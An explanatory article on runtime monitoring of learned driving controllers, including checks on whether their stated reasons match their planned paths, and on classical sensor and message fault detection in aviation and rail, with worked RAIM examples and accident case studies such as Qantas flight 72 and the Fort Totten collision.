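# Runtime monitoring of learned controllers: detecting unreliable behaviour and unreliable explanations

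## What a runtime monitor does and what it has to catch

A runtime monitor checks another component during operation and raises an alarm when a check fails. The pattern is old in safety engineering, but Kaakai and Raffi (2023) point out in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that engineers had to adapt it to machine learning. Learned controllers are a hard case because nobody writes the rules they follow. They use a neural network, trained on data, to turn sensor readings into steering, braking, flight or robot commands. A monitor has to assess the result from outside, usually within a fraction of a second. After an alarm, a human driver or a simpler fallback controller takes over.

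### A car that plans a path and gives a reason

A car's controller might receive images from several cameras ten times a second, along with a record of the car's recent motion. Each time, it produces a planned path for about the next six seconds and a sentence that gives a reason, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red. This is an end-to-end controller because one trained model turns raw sensor data into a planned path. It is also a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and produces actions. Text in which a model gives reasons for its action, like the sentence about the red light, is called stated reasoning or chain of thought.

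NVIDIA has built controllers of this kind, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of them. An encoder converts the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The language model extends this sequence with its reasoning and then a coarse version of the path, which a separate decoder turns into 64 waypoints spaced a tenth of a second apart. NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to output in its road tests, just short enough for ten plans a second. Because the reasoning comes earlier in the sequence, the path can depend on the reasoning but does not have to.

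Anyone can run Alpamayo 1.5, a later model in the family. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs of reason and path from it in simulation and labelled them by hand. Their figures describe this one model rather than the whole class, and NVIDIA has since released a successor.

### Why testing before release leaves gaps

Aviation has an established method for showing that software does what it should and nothing else. Under the DO-178C standard, engineers derive tests from written requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may hide an unintended function. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the supplier Collins Aerospace, explains that this method fails for a neural network because nothing in the network's source code traces back to a design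 intention. Measuring coverage doesn't help either, since a single image can exercise practically every line. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, SNCF, Renault, Thales and others, attribute the difference from classical software to the fact that a learned component's behaviour comes from data rather than instructions.

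That leaves testing on data, which also has a gap. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes how developers usually split one dataset into a training part and a test part. A good test score therefore predicts good performance only on similar data, but a controller on the road also meets inputs unlike those in its training data. These are called out-of-distribution inputs, and they can be quite ordinary. In a demonstration with a taxiing aircraft, Cofer's team deliberately trained a steering network on morning images only and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors had to intervene to maintain safety.

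Some errors remain even in familiar conditions. Kaakai and Raffi observe that machine-learning models rarely exceed 99 per cent accuracy. If one plan in a hundred were wrong, the car in the example would produce a wrong plan every ten seconds on average. Most of these would do no harm, because a new plan replaces each one after a tenth of a second. Kaakai and Raffi single out the danger of persistent errors, which last long enough to coincide with another fault in the system.

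A network's raw confidence score can be high in exactly the situations that call for a warning, so a runtime monitor cannot rely on it alone. Rahman and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks often make wrong predictions with high confidence on data that differ from their training and test sets. This happens partly because developers build most networks on the assumption that every input belongs to one of a fixed set of known categories, so the score is divided among those categories even when the image shows none of them. Later methods estimate uncertainty better than the raw score does.

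In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that the right answer is often unavailable during operation, so monitors use proxies instead, such as a shift in the input data. Because these proxies only tend to accompany failure, a monitor will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss failures.

### Misses, false alarms and delay

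Delseny and colleagues use "fault" for the cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure, and "failure" for the situation in which the system no longer performs its intended function. A useful alarm comes after the fault and before the failure. A missed detection is a failure for which the monitor raises an alarm too late or not at all. A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong. The detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm.

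Suppose a monitor catches *D* failures in time, misses *M*, raises *F* false alarms and correctly stays silent *Q* times. Its missed-detection rate is *M*/(*D*+*M*), its false-alarm rate is *F*/(*F*+*Q*), and its precision, the share of alarms that are justified, is *D*/(*D*+*F*). Yu and colleagues tried a simple monitor that raises an alarm whenever another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. Of 100 planned paths, 9 were unsafe. The monitor caught 4 of these and missed 5, and it raised false alarms on 33 of the 91 safe paths. Its missed-detection rate was therefore 56 per cent, its false-alarm rate 36 per cent and its precision 11 per cent. Even if it had caught all nine, its precision would have been only 21 per cent, because unsafe paths are rare and the 33 false alarms would still have outnumbered the justified ones.

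Some delay is unavoidable. Kaakai and Raffi give the example of an output that begins to oscillate, which a monitor needs several readings to confirm. At 50 km/h the car covers about 1.4 metres between one plan and the next, so it travels about 14 metres while a monitor waits for ten plans.

The monitor in Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, shows how misses and delays occur in practice. FSD relies on cameras alone, and a degradation detection system is supposed to warn the driver when they no longer work well enough. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed the first stage of an inquiry into this monitor. Its report, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants, or alerted the driver only immediately before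 impact, too late to help. Tesla concluded that an update to the monitor might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA has not yet found a defect, but it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This looks like a common-mode failure, though NHTSA does not use the term. In such a failure, one cause makes redundant channels, or a controller and its monitor, fail together. Poor visibility can plausibly hide the car ahead from the controller and also defeat a monitor that depends on the same cameras. Kaakai and Raffi make it a design principle that monitor and controller should share no such weakness.

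Engineers can rule out some of these situations in advance by defining an operating domain, which is the conditions of place, weather, speed and light in which a system is meant to work. Kaakai and Raffi did this for a network that inspects welds in photographs from a Renault plant. They described the domain by image brightness and blur, and found its limits by testing the network on altered images. Outside those limits, the network's score dropped sharply. Unfamiliar situations can still occur inside the domain. A sofa on a dry, sunlit motorway is within most operating domains but may be unlike anything in the training data.

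### Four places to take a reading

Cofer lists monitors on a learned component's inputs, internal state and outputs, and on the state of the whole system, such as an aircraft's position on the runway. For the car, it makes sense to group outputs and system state together as planned actions, since both concern where the vehicle is going, and to add explanations as a new category. A monitor can then check the inputs, the internal signals, the planned actions or the explanations.

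**Inputs.** A check on the camera image can detect that the image is too dark to use. When the French testing laboratory LNE tried the weld monitor, it caught 99 per cent of the markedly darkened images, although about a fifth of its alarms on them were false. An input check misses a wrong plan made from a good image. Yu and colleagues adapted SelfOracle, which flags camera images that a network cannot reconstruct well, and tested two versions. One caught three of the nine unsafe paths and the other caught none.

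A monitor can compare the activity of the network's neurons with a record of their activity during training. Rahman and colleagues describe several such designs. The monitor can flag a sharp, well-lit image of, say, an overturned lorry if the image produces a pattern of activity that never arose in training. It would miss an error the network learned from its training data, because the accompanying pattern is familiar.

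**Planned actions.** A monitor can compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users. This can catch a path that cuts across an oncoming car, whatever earlier error produced the path. The monitor will miss a smooth path through a red light if it has no separate information about the light. Such information is sometimes missing in practice. Yu and colleagues left out two stronger monitors because their simulator does not supply traffic-light states or physical boundaries.

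**Explanations.** In one reported case, the stated reason called for a lane change, but the path turned left into the kerb. Comparing the text with the path reveals this conflict but misses cases in which the two agree on a dangerous action. The text can also give no sign that the driving is failing. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added heavy noise to the camera images of Alpamayo-R1 and found that the path failed while the explanations remained coherent but irrelevant to safety. The share of failures caught by checking for changes in the wording fell to 63.3 per cent. That check also needed a clean copy of each image for comparison, which is not available to a car on the road.

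Cofer questions whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the network they guard, a doubt that applies to all four. They plainly can for image brightness. This is much less clear for free text, because the monitor that reads the text is usually another language model, which has out-of-distribution inputs of its own.

### When the action and the reason come apart

Yu and colleagues count a stated reason as reliable if its claims about the scene are correct, the manoeuvre it proposes is safe, and those claims justify the manoeuvre. They label the safety of the path separately. Their totals break down the 150 pairs as follows.

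| Planned path | Stated reason | Pairs | Check that could expose the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sound | 91 | None needed |
| Unsafe | Sound | 9 | Path against the stated manoeuvre |
| Safe | Unsound | 42 | Reason against the scene |
| Unsafe | Unsound | 8 | Path against the surroundings, ignoring the reason |

One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and the team picked scenes for variety, so the counts don't indicate how often each case occurs in traffic.

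When the path is wrong but the reason is sound, a monitor can check the path against the reason. Seven of the nine unsafe paths in that row departed from the manoeuvre described in the text. The other two followed it and were still unsafe, so this check is not enough by itself.

The most common problem in the table is a right action with a false explanation. In one case, the stated reason for the car to keep its distance was a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Keeping its distance would be harmless, and the mistake can be found only by comparing the text with the camera images. Braking hard whenever a monitor finds such a mistake would be a poor policy, because 16 per cent of the unsound reasons came with an unsafe path, compared with 9 per cent of the sound ones, and this small difference comes from a small sample. A false reason is still harmful, because it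 misleads accident investigators and causes errors in any monitor that uses it as a reference.

Checking that the path matches the stated reason doesn't help when both are wrong. Another reason in the set was to nudge left to overtake, while an oncoming car was in the opposing lane. A path that followed it would match the text, and only a check against the surroundings could stop it.

A sound explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not name what produced the output. For example, the text may correctly mention a red light when something else caused the vehicle to brake. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from the recorded text and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires intervention to assess. For a model to be mechanistically faithful,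 the observation must influence the action through the reasoning. If an experimenter replaces the text with one that calls for a right turn, the path should turn right, and there should be no side channel through which the camera images could restore the old path.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an experiment of this type on Alpamayo 1.5. Reasons that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration were inserted in the same scene, and the paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's motion history. Yu and colleagues cite *VLADriveBench*, which found that the same model's reasoning does shape its actions. This disagreement is unresolved, and it affects what a monitor can conclude when the text and the path agree. If the path follows from the text, an error in the text carries over to the path, so the two can agree and both be wrong. If the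 model produces them in parallel, their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence, though both still depend on the same cameras.

### Monitors that explain themselves

Checking the controller's explanations and explaining an alarm are separate tasks, and a monitor may do only one of them. The weld monitor reports the cause of its alarm, a dark or blurred image, but does not check any explanations. Yu and colleagues tested a model, Jev 1.14, that compares the car's stated reason with its path but returns only probabilities, without explaining them.

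Some of their other monitors do both, and one case shows the risk. The car's stated reason was to keep its distance from a slow vehicle ahead, and its planned path had it speeding up slightly, from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second. A small language model flagged the pair as inconsistent on the grounds that accelerating conflicted with keeping a distance. This explanation sounds plausible, but the human annotators judged the path and reason consistent, and the language model had data only on the car's own motion, not on the gap between the two vehicles.

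## Detecting degraded inputs in aircraft and trains

Aircraft and railway engineers had to keep computers from acting on bad sensor data long before learned controllers existed. Their checks work on single numbers, such as an angle, a speed or a distance, and on short messages. With data this simple, engineers can state which errors a check catches and how often it raises a false alarm, which is much harder to do with a camera image.

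### Flags, ranges and rates of change

On many airliners, sensor units send each reading as a 32-bit word over a data bus called ARINC 429. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, such as airspeed, and most of the others hold the value. Two bits form a validity flag, which the sending unit uses to mark the value as normal, a test, not computed or the result of a failure. The last bit is a parity bit, which the sender sets so that the word contains an odd number of ones. A receiver that counts an even number discards the word.

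The flag is reliable only if the sending unit diagnoses itself correctly. A unit that does not detect its own fault marks the bad value as normal, so the receiving computer needs its own checks.

A range check rejects values that are physically implausible, and a rate-of-change check rejects jumps that are too fast. The angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is a few degrees in cruise. If a computer reads it 25 times a second and it jumps from 2° to 50° between consecutive readings, it would have to be changing at 1,200 degrees per second. No airliner's angle of attack can change that fast, so both a rate-of-change check and a range check with an upper limit of 30° would reject the 50° reading.

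Some computers instead use a rate limiter, which caps how fast the value in use can move towards a new reading. A short spike then has little effect, but a genuine change arrives late. None of these checks detects a sensor that has frozen at a plausible value or drifts slowly. To detect those faults, the computer needs something to compare the reading with.

### Three sensors and a median

When two sensors disagree, the computer can tell that there is a fault but not which sensor has it. With three, it can use the median, the middle value. If three airspeed sensors read 270, 271 and 180 knots, the average is about 240, which is 30 knots too low, but the median is 270. If only one sensor is faulty, the median is never outside the range of the two healthy readings.

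The computer can also compare each sensor with the median and stop using one that deviates too far for too long. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes this logic on the Airbus A330. The aircraft's flight control computers compare three angle-of-attack values every 40 milliseconds. If one value differs from the median by more than a threshold for more than a second, the computers reject all air data from the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. The threshold allows for ordinary differences between healthy sensors, and the one-second wait allows for brief disturbances, but both delay the detection of a real fault.

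Two sensors that fail in the same way will outvote the healthy one. Airbus had identified this possibility for the A330 and judged it extremely improbable that two units would fail at the same time. That judgement is reasonable for independent faults but not for common-mode failures. Airliners measure airspeed with forward-facing pitot tubes, and ice can block more than one of them at once. Air France flight 447 lost reliable airspeed readings this way in 2009, before it crashed into the Atlantic. Adding more pitot tubes of the same design gives little protection against this.

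### Estimating airspeed from other instruments

A computer can instead estimate airspeed from instruments that work on a different principle. In steady level flight, the lift of the wing equals the aircraft's weight *W*. Lift also equals ½*ρV*²*SC*, where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the airspeed, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient, which engineers know from the angle of attack and the position of the flaps. Solving for the speed gives

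*V* = √(2*W* / *ρSC*)

For an aircraft with a mass of 200 tonnes, a wing area of 360 square metres and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives 133 metres per second, or 259 knots, using the density of air at sea level. This is the equivalent airspeed, which differs from the cockpit reading only by modest corrections. If all three pitot tubes gave 180 knots, a vote would accept that reading, but the estimate would expose the error. At 180 knots, the wing would need about twice the lift coefficient to carry the aircraft, and so a much larger angle of attack.

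The estimate is less precise than a reading from a working pitot tube. An error of 10 per cent in the lift coefficient changes the estimated speed by about 5 per cent, or 13 knots here, so the alarm threshold has to be larger than that. The method also needs good angle-of-attack data. A second estimate, calculated from satellite or inertial ground speed and the last known wind, doesn't need angle-of-attack data but becomes less accurate as the wind changes.

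### How RAIM checks a satellite position

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) extends the comparison of sensors to measurements of different quantities. A GPS receiver measures its distance to each satellite in view. The receiver cannot take a vote among these distances because they differ, but they all depend on the same four unknowns, which are the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites are enough to solve for these. With five or more, the receiver can also check whether the measurements are consistent.

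The calculation starts from an approximate position. Close to it, a small change in the unknowns changes each distance almost in proportion, so a linear model describes the measurements:

*y* = *Gx* + *e*

Here *y* lists the *n* differences between the measured distances and those expected at the approximate position. The vector *x* contains the *p* unknown corrections, the matrix *G* gives the effect of each unknown on each distance, and *e* contains the measurement errors. RAIM assumes that the errors of healthy measurements are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a known standard deviation *σ*. If *σ* differs between satellites, the receiver first divides each row of the model by the *σ* of that row's satellite.

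Next, the receiver finds the corrections that fit the measurements best, in the sense that the sum of squared differences between *y* and *Gx* is as small as possible. This least-squares solution is

*x̂* = (*G*ᵀ*G*)⁻¹*G*ᵀ*y*

The residuals, *r* = *y* − *Gx̂*, are the differences left after the fit. The receiver squares them, adds them up and divides by *σ*². If all measurements are healthy, the result follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − *p* degrees of freedom, because the fit estimates *p* unknowns from *n* measurements. Engineers choose a false-alarm rate, such as 1 per cent, and use this distribution to find the threshold that the result would exceed with that probability when all measurements are healthy. The receiver raises an alarm if the result is above the threshold.

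Suppose four sensors measure the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their readings are 100.2, 99.8, 100.1 and 104.0. The least-squares estimate is the average, 101.025. The residuals are −0.825, −1.225, −0.925 and 2.975, and their squares add up to 11.89. With four measurements and one unknown, there are three degrees of freedom. The threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is therefore 11.34, and the monitor raises an alarm. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 16.27, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

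The alarm does not identify the faulty sensor. To find it, the monitor can leave out one reading at a time and repeat the test with the other three. The threshold at 1 per cent is then 9.21, because two degrees of freedom remain.

| Reading left out | Average of the others | Sum of squared residuals | Consistent at 1 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.2 | 101.30 | 10.98 | No |
| 99.8 | 101.43 | 9.89 | No |
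| 100.1 | 101.33 | 10.75 | No |
| 104.0 | 100.03 | 0.09 | Yes |

Only the set without the 104.0 reading is consistent, so the monitor can exclude that sensor and continue with an estimate of 100.03. Exclusion needs one more measurement than detection, which for GPS means six satellites instead of five.

### How large an error can pass the test

The estimate can be inaccurate even when the sum is below the threshold, so the receiver also computes a bound on the position error, called a protection level. The error has only a small, specified probability of exceeding this bound without triggering an alarm.

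In the example, a bias of size *b* on one sensor moves the average by *b*/4. Without noise, it would raise the sum of squared residuals by ¾*b*². Noise can offset part of this increase, so a bias only slightly above the threshold will often go undetected. At the 1 per cent setting, the bias has to reach about 7.2 for the test's miss rate to fall to one in a thousand. A bias of that size moves the average by 1.80. Random noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5 and exceeds 1.55 in any one direction only once in a thousand times. Adding 1.80 and 1.55 gives a protection level of 3.35. If one sensor fails, by whatever amount, the error will exceed 3.35 without an alarm in only about one case in a thousand.

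The 0.1 per cent setting makes false alarms ten times rarer, but the bias has to reach about 8.0 before the test detects it as reliably as before. The protection level rises to 3.55.

For GPS, the ratio of position error to residuals differs from satellite to satellite, and the receiver uses the largest. It can calculate this ratio from the satellites' positions alone, before any fault occurs. If the satellites are badly spread across the sky, a large position error may produce only small residuals, so the protection level is high. The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit for the operation, which is 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) horizontally for a non-precision approach. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the crew cannot rely on RAIM for that approach, even if all the satellites are working correctly.

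RAIM cannot detect errors that fit the model. If all four sensors in the example read 5 too high, the average is also 5 too high, but the residuals stay the same. In GPS, the clock correction absorbs an equal error in all distances, so the position does not move. The dangerous errors are those that match some false position, such as errors from a coordinated set of counterfeit satellite signals, because they shift the computed position without changing the residuals. The same limit applies when engineers use RAIM on a neural landing system, where all the measurements can come from one camera image.

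### How spikes passed the filter on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. It had three air data inertial reference units, which supply airspeed, angle of attack and other flight data. One of them began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down so abruptly that almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

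The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault. Many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. The unit flagged its inertial data as invalid but sent the false angle-of-attack values as valid, and its self-test had no check for this type of fault. A parity bit also cannot detect a data word that the processor has assembled incorrectly but in a valid format. The flight control computers therefore had to determine whether the values were valid.

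Those computers used the median for most quantities, but not for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way, and the median would then be one of their readings even if sensor 1 were closer to the truth. Airbus therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change. If either sensor deviated too far from the median of all three, the computer ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. It then accepted one sample of the current average without the rate limit or the comparison with the median, and returned to normal operation.

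This was safe as long as a fault either was gone after 1.2 seconds or lasted the full second needed for the computer to reject the unit. Two short spikes met neither condition if the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus reconstructed the first dive in simulation, with a true angle of 2.3° and a second spike of 50.6°.

| Time from the start of the first spike | Sensor 1 | Flight control computer |
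|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Jumps to a false value | Holds the last good value, 2.3° |
| Less than 1 s | Returns to normal | Does not reject the unit, because the spike was too short |
| Up to 1.2 s | Jumps to 50.6° | Still holds 2.3° and does not start a new hold |
| 1.2 s | Still at 50.6° | Accepts the average of 50.6° and 2.3°, about 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Returns to normal | Lowers its value only gradually, because of the rate limiter |

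An angle of 26° means the wing is about to stall or has stalled, so two protective functions responded. One contributed 4° of nose-down elevator and the other 6°. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the protections overrode him for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its assigned altitude. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

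Two of the safeguards made the result worse. The rate limiter, which normally suppresses a spike, kept the false value high after the spike had ended. Averaging hid how implausible the reading was. The computers would have switched to a mode without the stall protection if their selected value had exceeded 30°, but that value was an average, which stayed below 30° even though the spike was far above it. Each computer has a second channel that repeats the calculation, but both channels use the same sensor units.

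A plain median would have ignored both spikes, since sensors 2 and 3 were healthy throughout. Airbus had given up the median for a good reason, but the change left the system vulnerable to a different fault. The new filter correctly handled a sudden step, a steady drift and a single spike. According to the ATSB, however, the design and testing process had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Investigators found no other case of such a dive in more than 28 million flight hours, and only three occurrences of the underlying fault in 128 million hours of unit operation, so ordinary testing was unlikely to produce the failure by accident. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one of the three units no longer affects it, as ATSB (2011) confirmed when it closed the safety issue.

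### A train position with a growing error

Trains under the European Train Control System (ETCS) measure how far they have travelled since the last balise, a beacon fixed between the rails. This measurement, called odometry, relies on sensors such as wheel counters, often together with radar. A wheel that spins while the train accelerates makes the measured distance too long, and one that slides during braking makes it too short. These errors add up, so the onboard computer keeps an interval around the estimated position and widens it as the train travels. The interval shrinks when the train passes the next balise, whose location is known.

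UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), a specification by the group of companies that supply ETCS equipment, limits the error in a measured distance *s* to 5 metres plus 5 per cent of *s*, in either direction. After a measured kilometre, the limit is 55 metres, so the front of the train is between 945 and 1,055 metres past the beacon.

This error makes trains brake earlier. Suppose a train runs at 160 km/h and must not pass a point 3,000 metres beyond the last beacon. If its brakes slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second, it needs 1,411 metres to stop, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. With perfect odometry, it could wait until 1,589 metres. The emergency braking calculation has to place the train as far forward as the interval allows, however. At the UNISIG limit, the condition is

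*s* + 5 + 0.05*s* = 1,589

which gives *s* = 1,509 metres. If the odometer happens to be exactly right, the train stops 80 metres short of the limit. A second beacon at 1,400 metres would reduce this loss to 14 metres, because the odometer would have measured only 175 metres since the reset.

Speed errors matter about as much. UNISIG allows an error of 2 km/h at low speed, rising to 12 km/h at 500 km/h. For this train, travelling at 160 km/h, the allowed error is 4.8 km/h, and braking from 164.8 km/h instead of 160 takes another 85 metres.

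The interval, like the protection level in RAIM, gives the braking calculation a bound on the position error, so that the train can stay safe even when its position is inaccurate. The danger is an interval that is too narrow. ERTMS Users Group's *Railways Localisation System Localisation Performance Requirements from use cases* (2019), by an association of railways that use the system, describes the safety-critical case as one in which the train is outside its calculated interval and nothing detects this. If sliding wheels made the odometer in the example read 10 per cent too low, the train would be 1,676 metres past the beacon when the reading reached 1,509, and it would stop 87 metres beyond the limit. UNISIG therefore requires the onboard equipment to calculate a safe interval even during a malfunction, when the 5 per cent rule may no longer hold. To do so, the equipment has to detect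 the slide by other means, such as comparing wheel and radar measurements.

An interval that is too wide is safe but reduces capacity. For normal running, the ERTMS Users Group asks for an error of no more than 10 metres below 40 km/h and, at higher speeds, no more than the distance covered in one second. At 160 km/h, that distance is 44 metres, and the UNISIG rule guarantees this accuracy only within about 790 metres of a beacon. For parking and coupling, the railways want an error of no more than 1 metre, which is less than the fixed 5 metres in the rule. Developers are now working on other types of positioning sensor. Europe's Rail's *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025) sets out new performance criteria for these sensors, in place of an interval that grows and resets.

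### When an expected beacon does not appear

When a train misses a beacon, the interval keeps growing, and the train may also miss information the beacon was supposed to deliver. ETCS therefore announces beacons in advance, a function called linking. *Linking* (2023), an entry in the glossary of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), describes it as protection against missing data. According to ERA's *Linking information* (2023), the train receives the distances between groups of beacons, their identity and orientation, and the action to take if a group does not appear within given limits. The stretch between these limits is the expectation window, which ERA's *Expectation window* (2023) defines as the interval in which the train accepts the group.

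The width of the window depends on the error interval. If the next beacon is 1,400 metres away, and ignoring small errors in its surveyed position, the UNISIG limit allows the odometer to read between 1,329 and 1,479 metres when the train reaches it. If the odometer passes 1,479 metres without a signal, the onboard computer treats the beacon as missed. The computer also does not count a beacon that appears before 1,329 metres.

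This comparison also checks the odometer. If a beacon is detected outside its window, the beacon may be in the wrong place, or the odometer may be wrong by more than the permitted error. The onboard computer cannot tell which from the mismatch alone, just as a disagreement between two sensors does not show which is faulty. The detection delay is measured here as a distance. If a beacon is dead and the odometer is accurate, the train travels 79 metres past the beacon before the window closes.

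For each group, the engineers who plan the line choose whether the train makes an emergency stop, applies the normal service brake or continues without a reaction. The last option suits beacons that only improve the position estimate, but even then the train applies the service brake if it misses two announced groups in a row.

Braking is a reasonable response to missing data because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft in cruise cannot stop, so the A330's computers held an old value and kept using it to control the aircraft.

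### Checking messages for loss, delay, repetition and corruption

Trains also receive data by radio, including movement authorities, which tell them how far they may go. The European standard EN 50159 covers safety-related messages sent over networks not designed for safety. It treats the network as untrusted and puts the checks in the equipment at both ends. The Estonian standards body lists a new edition as valid from 1 September 2026 (EVS, 2026). According to the overview in iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026), a message must come from the stated sender, be unaltered, arrive in time and be in the correct order.

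Many things can damage a message, from broken wires and lightning to human error. The draft of the new edition, iTeh Standards' *prEN 50159:2025* (2025), groups their effects into seven basic errors. The list describes what happens to the message, so engineers don't have to foresee every cause. OPC Foundation's *Safety measures*, part of a standard for industrial equipment, assigns checks to the errors in a very similar list. Its assignments, applied to the seven railway errors, are as follows.

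| Error | What happens | Checks that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A message is lost | Sequence number, timeout |
| Repetition | An old message arrives again | Sequence number, timeout |
| Re-sequencing | Messages arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number |
| Insertion | An additional message appears | Sequence number |
| Delay | A message arrives too late | Timeout |
| Corruption | The content changes | Safety code |
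| Masquerade | A false message looks genuine | Sequence number, sender identifier, safety code |

A sequence number changes predictably from one message to the next. If a receiver gets numbers 41, 42 and 44, message 43 is missing. The receiver can detect this gap only when a later message arrives, so it also needs a timeout to detect a connection that has gone silent. A time stamp from the sender shows how old a message is, if the receiver can relate the sender's clock to its own. At 160 km/h, a vehicle travels 44 metres for every second of message age that the receiver permits.

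A safety code is a short block of bits that the sender calculates from a message's content. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the result differs from the code it received. If corruption scrambles the bits at random, a 32-bit code fails to detect it about once in 4.3 billion corrupted messages. That figure does not apply to deliberate changes, because an attacker who knows the method can calculate a matching code.

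The iTeh Standards draft divides networks into three categories. In Category 1, the designer controls the network, and its equipment and properties are fixed. Category 2 networks are open, with unknown participants or variable properties, but the risk of unauthorised access is negligible. In Category 3, that risk is not negligible, and messages need further protection under cybersecurity standards, typically a code that depends on a secret key.

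None of these checks shows that the content is true. The draft excludes misuse by authorised sources, intentional or not. The false angles of attack on Qantas flight 72 were comparable, since the faulty unit was an authorised sender. If a processor swaps two values before it calculates the code, the code will still match the wrong value.

### The track circuit that showed a clear track at Fort Totten

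On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people on the moving train died, including its operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

The Metro detected trains with track circuits. A transmitter at one end of a section of track sends an audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, and the signal no longer reaches the receiver. The system therefore registers a train whenever the signal is missing. The design is meant to fail safely, because a dead transmitter or a broken wire also cuts off the signal and stops traffic.

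Metro staff called a block "always-reporting" if its circuit showed a train when none was there (a false alarm) and "non-reporting" if it showed a clear track when a train was present (a missed detection). The circuit's design makes false alarms much more likely than missed detections, but it assumes that only the rails can carry a valid signal to the receiver.

This assumption was false at Fort Totten. The circuit's electronics had developed a parasitic oscillation, an unwanted, self-generated signal. According to Metro Magazine (2009), the NTSB found that this signal came from the transmitter module, looked like a valid one and bypassed the rails by an unintended path. The receiver therefore kept registering a signal while a train stood in the section. Verifying the sender's identity, as in EN 50159, would not necessarily have helped, because the signal came from the circuit's own equipment.

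According to the NTSB findings quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure of Both Track*, the fault began on 17 June, five days before the crash, when workers replaced a component that connects the circuit to the rails and then increased the transmitter's power. From then on, the circuit wrongly showed a clear track. Train operators did not report a problem, which the NTSB linked to the system also slowing trains in normal operation to keep them apart.

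According to an NTSB letter on the accident, once the circuit detected the train ahead, number 214, the control system should have sent it a suitable speed and ordered the following train, number 112, to keep its distance. Because the circuit did not detect train 214, the system stopped sending it speed commands and did not order train 112 to keep its distance.

The Metro had an earlier warning in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station also failed to detect stopped trains. Investigators tested the circuit's modules in 2009 and found the same oscillation, and archived data showed that the problem went back to at least 1988. The Metro had developed an improved test procedure after the Rosslyn incident, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed was familiar with it.

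A monitor that continuously compared neighbouring circuits could have detected the fault and stopped the following train. A train that leaves one section must appear in the next, so one that disappears between two working sections indicates a failed circuit. The faulty circuit could not detect the error on its own, because an empty track should also produce a strong, valid-looking signal.

### Redundant measurements and a known error model

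All of these methods need redundant measurements, meaning more information than the calculation requires. The extra information can come from a second sensor of the same type, from physics, as in the airspeed estimate, or from known geography, as with beacons. The sources also have to fail independently. Three pitot tubes blocked by the same icing count as one measurement, and a thousand pixels behind the same dirty lens are not much better.

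The methods also need a known error model, which describes how healthy measurements behave and how measurements can fail. In RAIM, the model is explicit, and the effect of a mistake in it is easy to calculate. If the true standard deviation in the four-sensor example were 2 instead of 1, healthy readings would exceed the 1 per cent threshold about 42 per cent of the time. If engineers assumed 2 when the true value was 1, the sum for the faulty readings would fall from 11.89 to 2.97 and would no longer trigger the alarm.

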